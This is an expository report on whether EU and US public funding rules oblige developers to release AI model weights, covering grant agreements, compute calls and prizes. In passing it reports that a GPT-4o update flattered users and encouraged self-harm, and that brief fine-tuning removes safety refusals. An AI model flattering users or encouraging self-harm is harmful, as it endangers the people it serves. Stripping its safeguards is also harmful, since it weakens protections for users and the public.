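# Open-science rules in public funding and the release of AI model weights

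## Who pays for public AI models, and what releasing one means

Open-science rules are the terms on which public funders ask researchers to share the work they fund. The rules first covered journal articles and later research data. Governments now also pay for AI models, through research grants, free time on public supercomputers and several other routes. Training a model produces a file of learned numbers, called weights, which is neither an article nor an ordinary dataset. Can the funder ask for that file, and may the developer refuse because publishing it would be dangerous?

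### Why nobody can take weights back

During training, a computer adjusts a model's weights, of which a large language model has billions, until the model does its task well. The file that stores the finished weights holds most of what the training produced. Anyone who has that file and hardware big enough to load it can run the model without asking its maker. Irene Solaiman (2023) pointed out in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that personal computers are unlikely to cope with the largest models, so a free download does not give everyone access.

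A reader who wants to use a method described in a paper still has to implement it, while someone who downloads a weights file already has a working model. Mistakes are also harder to correct after weights are released. Retracting a paper doesn't delete existing copies, but it achieves most of its purpose because readers learn not to rely on them. When a developer withdraws a model, existing copies work as well as they did before.

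Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI models in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which ran only on servers it controlled. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old one. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published later that year and which people were downloading over 3 million times a month when the paper was written. Hosting sites can take a model down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, considers this a real barrier to casual misuse. Removal does little to stop a determined person who has a copy or finds one elsewhere, and fixes reach only the users who choose to install them.

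As safeguards, developers train models to refuse certain requests and often add filters that check inputs and outputs. Someone who runs the model at home can leave the filters off. Removing the trained refusals takes a little more effort, because the user has to fine-tune the model, or continue its training on a small set of new examples. Researchers have tried to build models that resist this, but according to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can undo their protections. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards are already in circulation. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, notes that fine-tuning on harmless data can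 also weaken a model's refusals by accident.

Public funders still have good reasons to want open weights. A hospital can run such a model on its own machines and keep patient data on site, developers can adapt it to languages that large companies neglect, and some research into how models work internally requires the weights. The 2026 safety report says that benefits of this kind may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous. Tse and colleagues repeat this claim but omit the limit to weak models, which makes it much less convincing.

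The risk a release adds, usually called marginal risk, also depends on what people can already download. The *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, cites an estimate that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about three months. A public project whose model is well behind both gives a malicious user little that is new. The 2026 safety report warns about relying on marginal risk, because a series of small increases, each acceptable by itself, can add up to a large one.

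### From a paper to full open source

Seger and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, called the choice between open and closed release a false dichotomy, since developers have many options in between. Five forms of release cover most publicly funded projects.

| Form of release | What outsiders get | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Paper only | A description of the model and its test results | Anything, including releasing more later |
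| Hosted access | Use of the model through a website or a programming interface | Watch for misuse, block users, repair or withdraw the model |
| Gated weights | The file, once they have applied, identified themselves or accepted terms | Choose who receives the file, then try to enforce the terms |
| Open weights | The file, for anyone | Publish a better version and hope that users switch |
| Full open source | Weights, code and enough about the training data to study and change the model, under a free licence | The same as with open weights |

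Publishing an open article does not commit a project to any of the later rows of the table. In *Horizon Europe Open Science requirements in practice*, England, Tsoukala and colleagues (2026) tell EU grant holders that the free licence on their article covers its text and figures, and that they may use a different licence for the model.

The biggest step between rows is from hosted access to gated weights, because the file then leaves the developer's hands. Gating keeps out anonymous strangers. CFG suggests following the example of medical databases such as UK Biobank and letting only credentialed researchers download the most capable models. But gated weights become open if even one recipient leaks them, whether through carelessness or dishonesty.

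People confuse the terms in the last two rows, calling many models "open source" when only the weights are public. Meta's Llama models, for example, come with a restrictive licence and without training code, so they typically do not count as open source. BLOOM, from the BigScience collaboration, came with weights, data and code, but its licence forbids some uses. The label matters less for safety than one might expect, because the developer gives up control by publishing the weights, whatever the release is called.

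Tse and colleagues describe release as one-directional, because a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. A developer that waits can therefore still choose either. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that publishes weights itself, drew a rule from this in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), which is to proceed in steps and choose the most open option that the evidence supports at each one. But while a developer waits, outside researchers go without the model, and a publicly funded team may run out of money and staff before the later steps arrive.

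### Who pays, and who decides

A private developer decides alone whether to release a model's weights. CFG observes that the industry has no common standard for when to publish those of an advanced model, so one company can freely release what another holds back as too dangerous. When public money is involved, the funder may also have a say, and how much depends on how it pays.

Under a research grant, the funder pays for a project that researchers have proposed. Spichtinger and Siren explain in *The Development of Research Data Management Policies in Horizon 2020* that recipients of EU grants own their results and may exploit them. The initial decision about release is therefore theirs, but the grant agreement limits their freedom, and a particular funding competition can add its own call conditions. *Regulation (EU) 2021/695* (2021) established the current EU programme, Horizon Europe.

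A deployment grant funds putting technology to use rather than research. The EU's Digital Europe Programme is the main European example. Here too the recipient decides about release within the terms of a contract, but the contract is separate from Horizon Europe's, and Horizon Europe's open-science duties do not automatically apply to it. A prize rewards a result rather than a plan. The organiser has to include any publication requirement in the contest rules from the start, because a winner who already has the money has little reason to accept new terms.

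A compute allocation is a grant of processor time rather than cash. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), the EU body behind a network of shared supercomputers, makes such grants. Its *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) covers large language models and offers access for six months at a time. The supercomputer centre LUMI says that small AI firms get free access and other companies pay. Allocations can be large. Tilde, a Latvian firm, used 2 million GPU hours on LUMI to train a model with 30 billion parameters, according to the European Commission's *Europe's Open-Source AI Landscape*.

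Under EuroHPC JU's *FAQs*, users' general commitments are to acknowledge the computer in publications, contribute to dissemination events and submit a report. These don't include publishing weights. However, EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems* offers computer time to any European organisation for "Open Science research", meaning work whose results become openly accessible, and leaves further conditions to each call. Users therefore decide whether to publish weights, unless the terms of the call already specify this.

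National subsidies are harder to generalise about because each government negotiates terms with the developer or group of developers it picks to build a model for the country. The ministry might insist on open weights or exclusive use, or might not raise the subject, and the only way to find out is to read the agreement. A public institute that trains a model from its own budget has no contract with an outside funder, so its management decides whether to release the weights, subject to any general instructions from the government.

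One model can draw on several of these sources. Companies that take part in Horizon Europe or Digital Europe projects can apply to EuroHPC JU's science call, so a team may have to meet one set of conditions for the funding that pays its salaries and another for its computing time.

### A rule for research data

The EU's policy on sharing research data grew out of complaints about poor access. Spichtinger and Siren report that in a 2011 survey 87% of respondents disagreed that Europe had no access problem for research data, and 90% agreed that publicly funded data should in principle be free to reuse. The EU's research programme then had no data policy. After a public consultation in July 2013, the European Commission set up a pilot in the next programme, Horizon 2020, which had a budget of nearly €80 billion. The pilot first covered selected fields, but from 2017 open data became the default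 in all fields, with a right to opt out.

This pilot used the formula "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". The European Commission's *Guidelines on FAIR Data Management in Horizon 2020* (2016) pairs it with an assurance that projects could take part without opening all their data. Projects could opt out before or after signing the grant, and evaluators did not mark them down for it. The Commission was thinking mainly of the data a reader needs to check a published article, such as measurements, statistics, survey answers and interview recordings.

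The permitted grounds for opting out fitted such material: commercial protection, confidentiality, security, personal data, and a broader ground for cases where openness would jeopardise the project's main aim. Between 2014 and 2016, 35% of projects in the pilot's core fields opted out. The most common reason was intellectual property, followed by privacy and then by not expecting to produce any data.

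Horizon Europe kept the formula and made it a legal obligation. The European Research Executive Agency (REA) lists two mandatory practices in *Open science in Horizon Europe*: open access to publications and to research data. The wording of the grant agreement determines whether either requirement covers a model's weights.

Some of this logic applies quite well to models, because nobody can recall a published dataset or released model weights. Judging what is "necessary" is harder for models. A researcher can usually check a dataset for patients' names or trade secrets before depositing it, but the danger in a model is an ability that testers may miss and a later user can strengthen by fine-tuning.

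The two approaches also place the burden of proof on different people. Sharing is the default under the open-science rules, and REA requires researchers who restrict data to explain why in the project's data management plan. In the 2026 safety report, by contrast, the experts say developers should not release weights until they have evaluated the risks, with extra tests that allow for bad actors who fine-tune the model and remove its protections. A grant holder can face both demands over the same file, because the rules may require sharing it as soon as possible while the test results may be a reason to delay publication or never publish.

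### Five reasons for keeping weights back

Developers may withhold a model's weights for safety, because people could do serious harm with the model, or because the model itself behaves dangerously and nobody could withdraw it once it was released. They may also have other reasons. A company may want to sell the model, or someone else may hold copyright in the texts used to train it. The model could reveal personal information from its training data. A government may want to keep the technology in the country for reasons of sovereignty. These reasons can be hard to tell apart from outside, because the result is the same in every case: the weights are not released.

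The remedy depends on the reason for withholding the weights. A licence from the owner, or retraining on other texts, may solve a copyright problem. Removing personal data before training deals with much of the privacy problem. Commercial reasons tend to weaken as a model ages and loses its market. No payment or licence removes a safety reason, but it may also weaken once stronger models are freely available or defences improve.

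The distinction also helps test the suspicion, which is sometimes fair, that a developer who talks about safety is protecting a product. A developer worried about misuse should be willing to give vetted safety researchers access, even if they work for a rival, whereas one protecting sales would refuse the rival and sell access to nearly anyone else. Real cases will often be mixed.

Sovereignty is unusual because it can be a reason either to release a model's weights or to withhold them. CFG sees open weights as a way for Europeans to run AI on their own infrastructure without depending on foreign providers. The same wish for independence can lead a government to keep a model from foreign competitors.

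REA's list of exceptions to open data covers four of the five. It includes commercial exploitation and trade secrets, intellectual property rights, privacy and data protection, and "Union competitive interests", but not misuse by strangers. The nearest entry is "security rules", which England and Tsoukala (2024) explain in an earlier edition of their training slides as rules for projects that concern the EU's strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security. A university group that feared its biology model might help someone grow a pathogen would have to argue that the EU's security was at stake, or that preventing such harm was one of the group's own "legitimate interests".

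## Whether model weights fall under open-access duties

A team that trains a model with a standard Horizon Europe grant does not have to publish the weights. It must give open access to its peer-reviewed articles and, with exceptions, its research data, but the European Commission counts models as neither. Several other duties in the contract cover weights, but most of them let the team keep the weights private.

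*Open Science and Research Data Management* ranks the rules by legal force. The EU regulation comes first, followed by the model grant agreement, which sets the binding obligations of grant holders. An annotated version of the agreement explains those obligations, and a programme guide gives applicants practical advice. These two guides show how the funder interprets the agreement, but they cannot add duties to it. The outcome of a dispute over weights would therefore depend mainly on the wording of the agreement, the European Commission's *HE MGA* (2026), in its version of 1 June 2026.

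### Where models stand in the contract

The widest term in the contract is "results". The European Commission's *HE Programme Guide* (2025) describes results as whatever a project generates, including know-how, algorithms, prototypes, databases and trained researchers, so a file of weights is plainly a result. Open access concerns a smaller class, "research outputs", which are results that a project can give access to.

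In Annex 5 of the agreement, the European Commission divides research outputs into publications, data and "other engineered results and processes such as software, algorithms, protocols, models". The word "other" puts models outside both publications and data. The annex sets separate open-access duties for peer-reviewed publications and digital research data, but no standing duty to open other outputs, including models.

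Grant holders who publish an article must place a copy in a trusted repository by the day it appears. Readers must be able to open it immediately, under a licence that lets anyone reuse the text with credit (CC BY). These duties do not cover the weights of the model that the article describes. According to the Programme Guide, a team that plans to exploit its results may decide not to publish, and it then avoids these duties altogether.

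Grant holders must deposit data in a trusted repository and open it as soon as possible, within the deadlines they set in their data management plan. The licence must be CC BY, CC0 (which waives all rights) or an equivalent. If weights counted as data, these rules would apply to them, and grant holders would have to justify in the plan any decision to keep them closed.

By contrast, the Commission's Programme Guide describes open access to software, models, algorithms and similar outputs as "not required but strongly recommended". REA had already listed models under recommended practices in a July 2022 quick guide for researchers. The European Commission's *Annotated Grant Agreement* (2025) also lists models among the "other research outputs" and calls opening them best practice. But its explanation of the open-science duties does not mention weights, so applying the recommendation to them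 depends on treating them as part of the model.

### Could weights be data after all?

There is a respectable argument that model weights are research data. Annex 5 defines "research data management" but not "research data", and a weights file is digital, consists of numbers and came out of the funded work. The contract does not define "models" either. Scientists use the word for climate simulations and sets of equations as well as for neural networks, and the drafters may not have been thinking of language models. A trained model consists of code that specifies the calculation and numbers that the code loads, so a lawyer who wanted the weights released could argue that "models" means the code and that the numbers are data.

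The list names software and algorithms separately, so "models" would add very little if it meant only the code. This isn't conclusive, because the list gives examples and its entries overlap. Still, most people who ask for a trained model expect to receive the weights, and without them they would have to repeat the training.

The Annotated Grant Agreement further supports the argument. The data duty covers only data generated in the project, but the European Commission adds that this includes reused data which the project has "processed or modified in a systematic or methodical way". Training a model processes its training texts systematically. On this view, the weights are a heavily processed version of those texts.

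If a team downloads a large collection of web pages, removes duplicates, filters out spam and labels each page by language, the result is still a collection of texts, modified by a methodical process. The team can hardly deny that it is research data. Weights are not a modified collection of texts. Models memorise some passages, but nobody can read the whole collection from the weights as they could from a cleaned copy. The training data may therefore fall under the open-access duty while the model trained on it does not. AI developers often do the opposite, publishing weights and keeping the training data to themselves.

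Two other clauses of Annex 5 count against treating weights as data. One lets individual calls impose additional open-science practices, and the Commission's examples include open access to models. A call would not need to add this if the standard data duty already required it. The other, on public emergencies, extends open access to "any research output". The ordinary data clause is narrower, which suggests that the drafters did not intend it to cover every output.

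The better reading is that weights are not data under the standard agreement. The Commission recommends opening both software and other engineered results but requires neither, so classifying weights as one or the other does not change the duty. The classification may affect the choice of licence. The Programme Guide warns that Creative Commons licences other than CC0 are unsuitable for software and recommends established free or open-source software licences instead, but it has no separate advice for weights.

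Even if a court decided that weights were data, the team could still rely on the exceptions, which include its own legitimate interests, to keep them closed. But it would have to give its reason in writing and normally deposit the weights in a trusted repository by the end of the project, or by publication if an article relied on them. The European Commission explains that deposited files need not be open, because the purpose of depositing them is to let others find out that they exist. Depositing a dangerous model would still create another copy that could leak. The Commission allows a delay beyond the end of the project in exceptional cases, for example because of security rules.

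EU lawmakers could remove the doubt by defining research data in the next research programme (2028 to 2034). National governments were still negotiating the programme's rules on participation and dissemination in June 2026, when the Council of the European Union's *Horizon Europe Package* (2026) set out a revised draft.

### Duties that cover every result

Grant holders must disseminate their results "as soon as feasible", and this duty has no exemption for models, but they can meet it without publishing the weights. The European Commission defines dissemination as public disclosure "by appropriate means", and its annotations let the grant holder choose the format. The standard forms they list are a website, a conference presentation and a peer-reviewed article. A team that trains a model can therefore disseminate it through a good technical paper, just as a team that builds a new engine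 can disseminate it by explaining how it works.

Intellectual property, security rules and legitimate interests also limit the duty. These limits matter most to a team that does not want to describe its model in public either. According to the European Commission, a result that needs protection as a trade secret may not be disseminated at all.

A consortium member that plans to disseminate a result must normally give the other members 15 days' notice, and they have 15 days to object if they can show significant harm to their legitimate interests. If an objection succeeds, the result cannot be disclosed until the partners agree on safeguards, such as leaving out some material or delaying the release. Publishing weights is a form of dissemination, so a university cannot simply release a jointly built model if a company in the project objects.

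The duty to exploit results also covers weights, and it can conflict with openness. For up to four years after the project, funded participants must use their best efforts to exploit their results, directly or through someone else. They may sell access to a model, build a product on it or license it, even exclusively if the partners concerned have waived their access rights. Publishing the weights for others to build on might also satisfy the duty, but it isn't required. If nobody has exploited a result within a year of the project's end, the participants must normally advertise it on the Horizon Results Platform, an EU website.

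A team that considers its model too dangerous to share cannot easily leave it unused, because the contract calls for some effort to use it. However, exploitation includes further research outside the project, so a laboratory that keeps studying the model internally has a good argument that it is complying.

Some parties outside the developer's team have a right to the weights even if the public does not. Consortium partners get free access to results they need for their own part of the project, and access on fair and reasonable terms to results they need to exploit their own results. EU institutions can demand free access for developing, carrying out or monitoring EU policy, but not for commercial or competitive use. An EU body examining a model while preparing legislation could therefore ask for its weights.

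### Access for checking a paper

The agreement has two duties, of quite different strength, to help readers check a publication. The weaker one is a duty to inform. The repository entry for an article must tell readers about any research output they need to validate its conclusions, and the European Commission asks for a detailed description, directions for obtaining access, the version, and "potential parameters". In this list, "potential parameters" more naturally means the settings researchers used to run a tool than a model's weights, which AI researchers also call parameters.

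The stronger duty requires access to the results themselves. Under the model agreement it applies only where the call conditions activate it, but the European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027, General Annexes* (2026) activates it for all grants under the main work programme, requiring grant holders to provide access to "data or other results needed to validate the conclusions of scientific publications". Weights are results whether or not they are data, so the dispute over their classification does not affect this duty. Of the duties that apply to a project in ordinary circumstances, this is the one most likely to make a team give outsiders access to its weights.

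The team can give access to the weights without publishing them. The access may be digital or physical, and the team may protect its legitimate interests, for example with a confidentiality agreement. The clause does not specify who is entitled to access or who decides what they "need". What they need surely depends on what the paper claims. If it reports scores on a public test, an outsider can repeat the test through a website or programming interface. If it claims to have found where in the network the model stores a certain fact, nobody can check this without access to the weights, although the team could invite the checkers to work on its own machines.

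The open-access duty applies to peer-reviewed publications, but the validation clause refers to scientific publications without requiring peer review. AI researchers often describe a model in a technical report that never goes through peer review. Such a report could arguably trigger the duty to provide access for validation, even though the report itself would not have to be open access.

The General Annexes do not cover every Horizon Europe grant. The European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research, works under a separate programme, as do the European Innovation Council and the joint undertakings. England and colleagues tell grant holders that the validation duty does not apply to ERC projects. A team funded by the European Innovation Council or a joint undertaking has to check that funder's own documents.

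### The emergency clause

Only one of the generally applicable duties could force a team to release its weights publicly. If the funder requests it in a public emergency, grant holders must immediately deposit "any research output" and make it openly available under CC BY, CC0 or an equivalent licence. Models are research outputs by definition. The European Commission has also activated this clause for all grants under the main work programme, so a large number of contracts contain it, although it has not been used.

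During a pandemic, for instance, the Commission might ask a team to open a model that predicts how mutations change a virus. Such a model could help vaccine designers, but also someone trying to make the virus worse, and its release could not be undone when the emergency ended. The clause lets a team with a legitimate interest in keeping the model closed license it instead, on fair and reasonable terms, to organisations that need it for the emergency and commit to exploiting the resulting products and services quickly and broadly. The model would then stay out of general circulation, provided the licensees kept it secure.

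### What a recommendation is worth

Opening weights is voluntary under the standard contract, but applicants have a reason to offer it because Horizon Europe's evaluators score open-science practices, except in ERC calls. According to the European Commission, applicants lose marks if they don't explain how they will meet the mandatory practices, and gain marks for clearly explaining how they will follow the recommended practices that suit their project.

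Evaluators give up to 5 points for each of three criteria, and a full proposal needs at least 3 on each and 10 altogether. Open science is one of many items they consider under two of these criteria, scientific excellence and the quality of the team and its work plan. Half a point can separate the winners from the rest, so applicants might still be tempted to promise open weights. The Commission recommends open-science practices only "as appropriate" for the project, so applicants can explain why a particular model should stay closed, and a sensible evaluator should not mark down a well-argued explanation. It is unclear how often evaluators accept such explanations for AI models.

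The pressure to release weights is lighter after the grant begins. England and colleagues describe a reporting system with structured entries for the mandatory open-access requirements and free text for the encouraged practices. Project officers and reviewers check both. A missing article leaves a gap in the form, and the Commission can reduce a grant for breach of an obligation. If a project withholds its weights, the only sign may be that the free text doesn't mention them.

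### A consortium with a 7-billion-parameter model

Suppose a university, a research institute and a software company receive a grant under the main work programme, and their call adds no extra openness conditions. They train a language model with 7 billion parameters from scratch and describe it in a journal article. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up about 14 gigabytes, small enough for a good desktop computer. The table shows the grantees' open-access duties.

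| Product | Must they open it? | What else they owe |
|---|---|---|
| Journal article | Yes, on publication | A repository copy that describes the model and how to obtain access |
| Test scores, human ratings and new test questions | Yes, unless an exception applies | A deposit by publication, and a reason for anything closed |
| Cleaned training texts | Yes, unless an exception applies | The same; copyright or privacy will often justify closure |
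| Training and testing code | No, but recommended | Access for checking the article, if needed |
| Final weights | No, but recommended | Access for checking the article, if needed |
| Weights saved during training | No, but recommended | Usually nothing, unless the article makes claims about how training progressed |

The consortium's first deadline is for a data management plan, which it normally has to submit within six months of signing the grant, well before the article appears. It then has to update the plan halfway through the project and at the end. The Commission encourages but does not require projects to cover models in this plan as well as data. Doing so would be wise here because the partners would have to agree, before the company has built a product on the weights, whether to release them.

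If the consortium partners decide to release the weights, they should pick a licence, give each other the required notice and upload the file. If they decide against it, the article, the scores and the model description satisfy the open-access duties. The company can then sell access to the model while the university keeps experimenting with it, and both can count this as exploitation. If an outside researcher doubts a result, the consortium should be ready to offer a test account or, for claims about the model's internals, supervised access to the weights.

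If the consortium fine-tunes an existing model instead of training its own, the original weights are "background", the contract's term for what participants bring into a project, and only the new version is a result. The policy-access clause gives EU institutions no right to background. The original developer's licence may also restrict what the consortium can do with the new weights, whatever the grant agreement recommends.

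Digital Europe grants do not carry Horizon Europe's standard open-science duties. A grant could still require the consortium to disseminate its results, because the European Commission's annotated text includes a similar clause as an option for that programme.

### The same model with American money

The government-wide rules for US federal grants (2 CFR 200.315) define research data as recorded factual material that researchers commonly accept as necessary to validate findings. They exclude trade secrets and commercial information. Weights might well be necessary to validate a finding, but calling them factual material is a stretch, since they record no observation and are closer to an instrument that the researchers built.

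The definition determines what an agency must obtain from a grant holder when someone files a freedom-of-information request for the data behind published findings, and only if the government relied on those findings in an action with the force of law. It does not create a general duty to publish. Separately, the government keeps a right to obtain and publish data produced under its awards. An agency could choose to use that right to try to obtain a model, but the right does not put researchers under a standing duty to release one.

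The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, has required a data management and sharing plan since January 2023. Its policy covers recorded factual material good enough to validate and replicate findings, including data that never appear in an article. The consortium's test scores and human ratings would fit this description much better than its weights. NIH does link weights to data when a model was trained on protected human records, but this restricts sharing.

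The National Science Foundation (NSF) has used broader language. It expects researchers to share primary data, samples and "other supporting materials" from their work within a reasonable time and at no more than incremental cost, and it encourages them to share software. Weights could be supporting materials, which NSF expects researchers to share, or something like software, which it only encourages them to share. Their classification therefore has some practical importance under NSF's policy, while in Europe it hardly matters whether an output counts as software or something else.

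The "Gold Standard Science" executive order, which President Trump signed in May 2025, explicitly mentions models. It requires federal agencies to publish the data and models they used to produce scientific information that substantially affects important policies or private decisions, along with the source code where applicable. This duty falls on the agencies and covers material in their possession. The order would not require a university with a federal grant to publish its AI model, but an agency that obtained the model and based an influential assessment on it might have to publish it.

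## Where a duty to publish weights comes from

The standard contract for EU research mostly leaves the decision about weights to the team that trained them. A firm duty to publish weights usually comes from the conditions of a specific funding call, prize or allocation of computing time. Two teams in the same programme can therefore have quite different duties, and neither can work out its own from the programme's general rules.

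### How a call condition becomes binding

A call for proposals describes what the funder wants to pay for and on what terms, and it does not bind anyone who doesn't apply. The European Commission's *Cloud, data and artificial intelligence* (2024), a call under the Digital Europe Programme, shows how such terms become obligations.

Applicants accept the call conditions by submitting a proposal, and the Commission rejects proposals that don't comply. It then discusses the successful proposals with the applicants and may ask for changes, which they must make before signing the grant agreement. Annex 1 of the agreement lists the project's deliverables, the products the team must hand over. If these include model weights, the team is then contractually required to provide them.

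The Commission can reduce the grant if a team breaches the agreement. It normally pays 80% of the maximum grant in advance and recovers any overpayment at the end. A team that refused to hand over promised weights might have to return money it had already spent on salaries. The call sets no fixed deduction for a missing deliverable. A team with good safety reasons for withholding weights would be wise to ask for an amendment to the agreement well before the deadline.

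Such a duty is easy to miss. The requirement to supply weights is in the description of one of the call's four topics. Some 15 pages later, the Commission lists the optional clauses of the grant agreement, with "No" beside "additional dissemination obligations". A lawyer who checked only this list would conclude that the projects owed nothing beyond ordinary dissemination.

The other topics have different terms. In one, the Commission offered €5 million for a project that would, among other things, develop AI models to analyse a new kind of MRI scan. It mentioned making these models available, but only as an example of how the project might contribute to a European cancer-imaging initiative. In another, it offered €20 million for language technology and asked for a repository of models for public and industrial reuse, with the number of downloads as a measure of success. Nobody can download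 a model whose maker keeps the weights private, so this measure comes close to a duty to publish, although the topic doesn't mention weights.

### The €25 million call for an open model

The topic that does mention weights had a budget of €25 million, enough for one grant of the maximum size. The Commission wanted a large language model that covered all official EU languages and that small European companies could fine-tune for their own products. It would pay a consortium to scale up an existing European model.

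The Commission contrasted this model with existing open-source ones by promising to make "all relevant components" available, including anonymised training datasets, algorithms and model weights. It also listed all three as deliverables. Because weights are named explicitly, the question of whether they count as data, which is arguable under the standard research contract, doesn't arise here.

A consortium needed at least four independent organisations from three countries, and had two to three years for the work. The EU would cover half of its costs, or three quarters for small and medium-sized companies. The partners therefore had to pay a good part of the cost of a model whose components they would have to share. That may suit a university, or a company that sells services around a model, but is less attractive to a company that hopes to sell the model itself.

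The Commission, however, planned to restrict who could download the files. "To consider security concerns", a European entity would license the model and its components to European actors that met "the necessary conditions". The licensing entity had to be established in the EU and free from control by a non-EU country. The Commission suggested the AI-on-Demand platform, an EU-funded site for sharing AI tools, or a future European digital infrastructure consortium, a legal body that several governments set up together, but applicants could propose another entity.

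In practice this is gated access, even though the Commission called the model open source and promised an open licence. An open licence ordinarily lets recipients pass copies on to anyone, so one French user could send the model anywhere in the world. To keep it among European actors, the entity would have to forbid redistribution, and the licence would then not be open in the usual sense. The Commission did not explain how to reconcile the two aims. It also did not define the "necessary conditions", and the shorter portal text in Ideal-ist's *Making available a high performing open-source European foundation model for fine-tuning*, a page for applicants, omits them.

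The concern seems to have been foreign control more than misuse. Rules about where the licensing entity is based and who controls it may help keep the model from foreign governments and companies, but European actors could misuse it too. The entity could have used the "necessary conditions" to screen applicants for misuse, but the call didn't require this.

The Commission made validation of the model's safety one of the measures of success and asked for testing in line with the AI Act, which was not yet in force. But it did not specify what should happen if the model failed. As written, the terms would still have required a consortium to deliver the weights even if its tests showed that the model was dangerous. The consortium could have protected itself by stating in its proposal that it would deliver them only after the model had passed certain tests, because the deliverables in the contract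 are based on the proposal.

### A prize with an alternative to release

The Large AI Grand Challenge gave its winners more freedom. AI-BOOST, an EU-funded project that organises AI competitions, launched it in November 2023 with the European Commission and EuroHPC JU. Only small and medium-sized companies applying alone could enter, which excluded universities. According to the Commission's *The Large AI Grand Challenge is ongoing*, entrants had to propose a language model with at least 30 billion parameters, trained from scratch on one of two European supercomputers.

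The organisers received 94 proposals. The four winners were Lingua Custodia, Textgain, Unbabel and Tilde, according to *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*, published by CORDIS, the Commission's service for research results. They shared €1 million and 8 million GPU hours on LUMI and Leonardo. EuroHPC JU then found extra time on a third machine, MareNostrum 5, and the organisers gave 800,000 hours and some funding to the fifth-ranked company, Multiverse Computing.

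Each of the four winners received €250,000 and 2 million GPU hours. Even if an hour were worth only one euro, the computing time would be worth eight times the cash. The judges chose among plans, and the winners then had 12 months to train their models, so the prize is closer to a compute allocation than to an ordinary prize for finished work.

After that period, according to CORDIS, the five companies "will have to" either publish what their research found or release their models, with an open-source licence limited to non-commercial use. LUMI used the softer phrase "expected to" for the four original winners, and the newsletter Data Phoenix had reported the same expectation while the contest was open. The Commission's announcement of the contest did not mention release and referred applicants to separate documents. If a winner neither released its model nor published its findings, whether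 it had broken an obligation would depend on the contest documents.

The word "or" is important for safety. If a winner discovers in testing that its model gives real help to people who write malware, it can publish its findings, withhold the weights and still meet the terms of the prize. It does not need permission or have to persuade an official that the danger is serious enough. It also chooses after training, when it has a model to test, whereas a grant applicant has to promise weights before they exist.

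Winners with no safety concerns have the same freedom, so a company that wants to sell its model can publish a paper and withhold the weights. The public may then get little for 2 million GPU hours, especially if the paper has little detail. A funder could reduce this problem by asking winners who publish only a paper to explain why and to let outside researchers test the model.

The "or" also provides no protection against a careless winner. The terms in the announcements don't make release depend on a safety test, so a company could put a dangerous model online and still comply. The non-commercial licence would be little help. It gives the company grounds to sue a business that sells the model without permission, but it is unlikely to deter someone planning a crime. A licence that forbids commercial use also isn't open source by the usual definition, because open-source licences may not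 exclude fields of use.

The Commission has since held a larger contest, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, whose winner is to build an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages, according to the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026).

### What users of public supercomputers must publish

Most teams that train a model on a European public supercomputer get access by applying to one of EuroHPC JU's regular access tracks, not by winning a prize. The AI tracks run through the AI Factories, centres that combine supercomputers with training and technical support. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025) reserves up to 30% of EuroHPC JU's share of computing time for industrial innovation and up to 25% for science.

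The industrial part has three tracks of increasing size, and LUMI's *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories* lists their limits. Companies do not compete for access to the smallest track and can start within two working days, according to EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025).

| Access track | Who can use it | Size | What users must publish or report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Small companies and beginners in industry | Small, for one to three months | General duties only |
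| Fast Lane | Companies that already know supercomputers | Up to 50,000 GPU hours | General duties only |
| Large Scale | Companies with large models or applications | More than 50,000 GPU hours | General duties, and any extra terms of the call |
| AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects | Researchers, public bodies, and companies in EU-funded projects | A fixed amount for six months | General duties, any extra terms of the call, and the conditions of the project's own grant |

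EuroHPC JU expects acknowledgement, dissemination events and a final report from all its users. None of these general duties involves weights, but individual calls can add further duties.

EuroHPC JU (2024) set out these duties for an earlier AI track, which served companies and public bodies. The lead researcher had to submit a final report on the results within three months. EuroHPC JU could publish this report, with the team's names, from one year after the allocation ended. If the report never arrived, EuroHPC JU could refuse later applications from anyone on the team. Users who wanted more computing time therefore had a reason to write the report, but no comparable reason to share the model.

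Applicants to that track also promised not to use the results for military purposes. This promise binds only the applicant, so a company could publish its weights without breaking the promise, and any army could then download the model. To prevent military use, a funder needs to restrict who receives the weights as well as what the developer does with them.

The science track comes closest to an open-access condition, but EuroHPC JU's general offer of computer time for "Open Science research" predates the AI Factory tracks and does not mention models, so a team that published an open article about its work could reasonably argue that it had complied. The stronger duty will often come from the team's research grant. EU-funded research projects get priority on the science track, and EuroHPC JU approves their applications without further evaluation. Since it does not reconsider whether the model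 should be open, that depends on the terms of the grant.

The industrial tracks differ more in how closely someone examines the project. Tilde's allocation was 40 times the Fast Lane limit. A company on Fast Lane can fine-tune an existing model or train a small one, but to train a large model from scratch it has to go through Large Scale, where a panel of experts selects the projects. Large Scale would be the obvious place to start if EuroHPC JU ever attached safety tests or release conditions to its computing time. Smaller allocations would still deserve some thought, since removing a model's safeguards takes far less computing time than training it.

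### Open unless there is a reason

Under some calls, applicants should make their models open but can argue for an exception. One is a 2025 Horizon Europe call for scientific foundation models, which are general models that researchers can adapt to many tasks in one field. It covers materials, climate, environmental pollution and agriculture. According to the text in CORDIS's *AI Foundation models in science (GenAI4EU) (RIA)*, applicants should make their models available to scientists as open models with source code and, where possible, the training data and anything else needed for full reuse, "unless justified otherwise".

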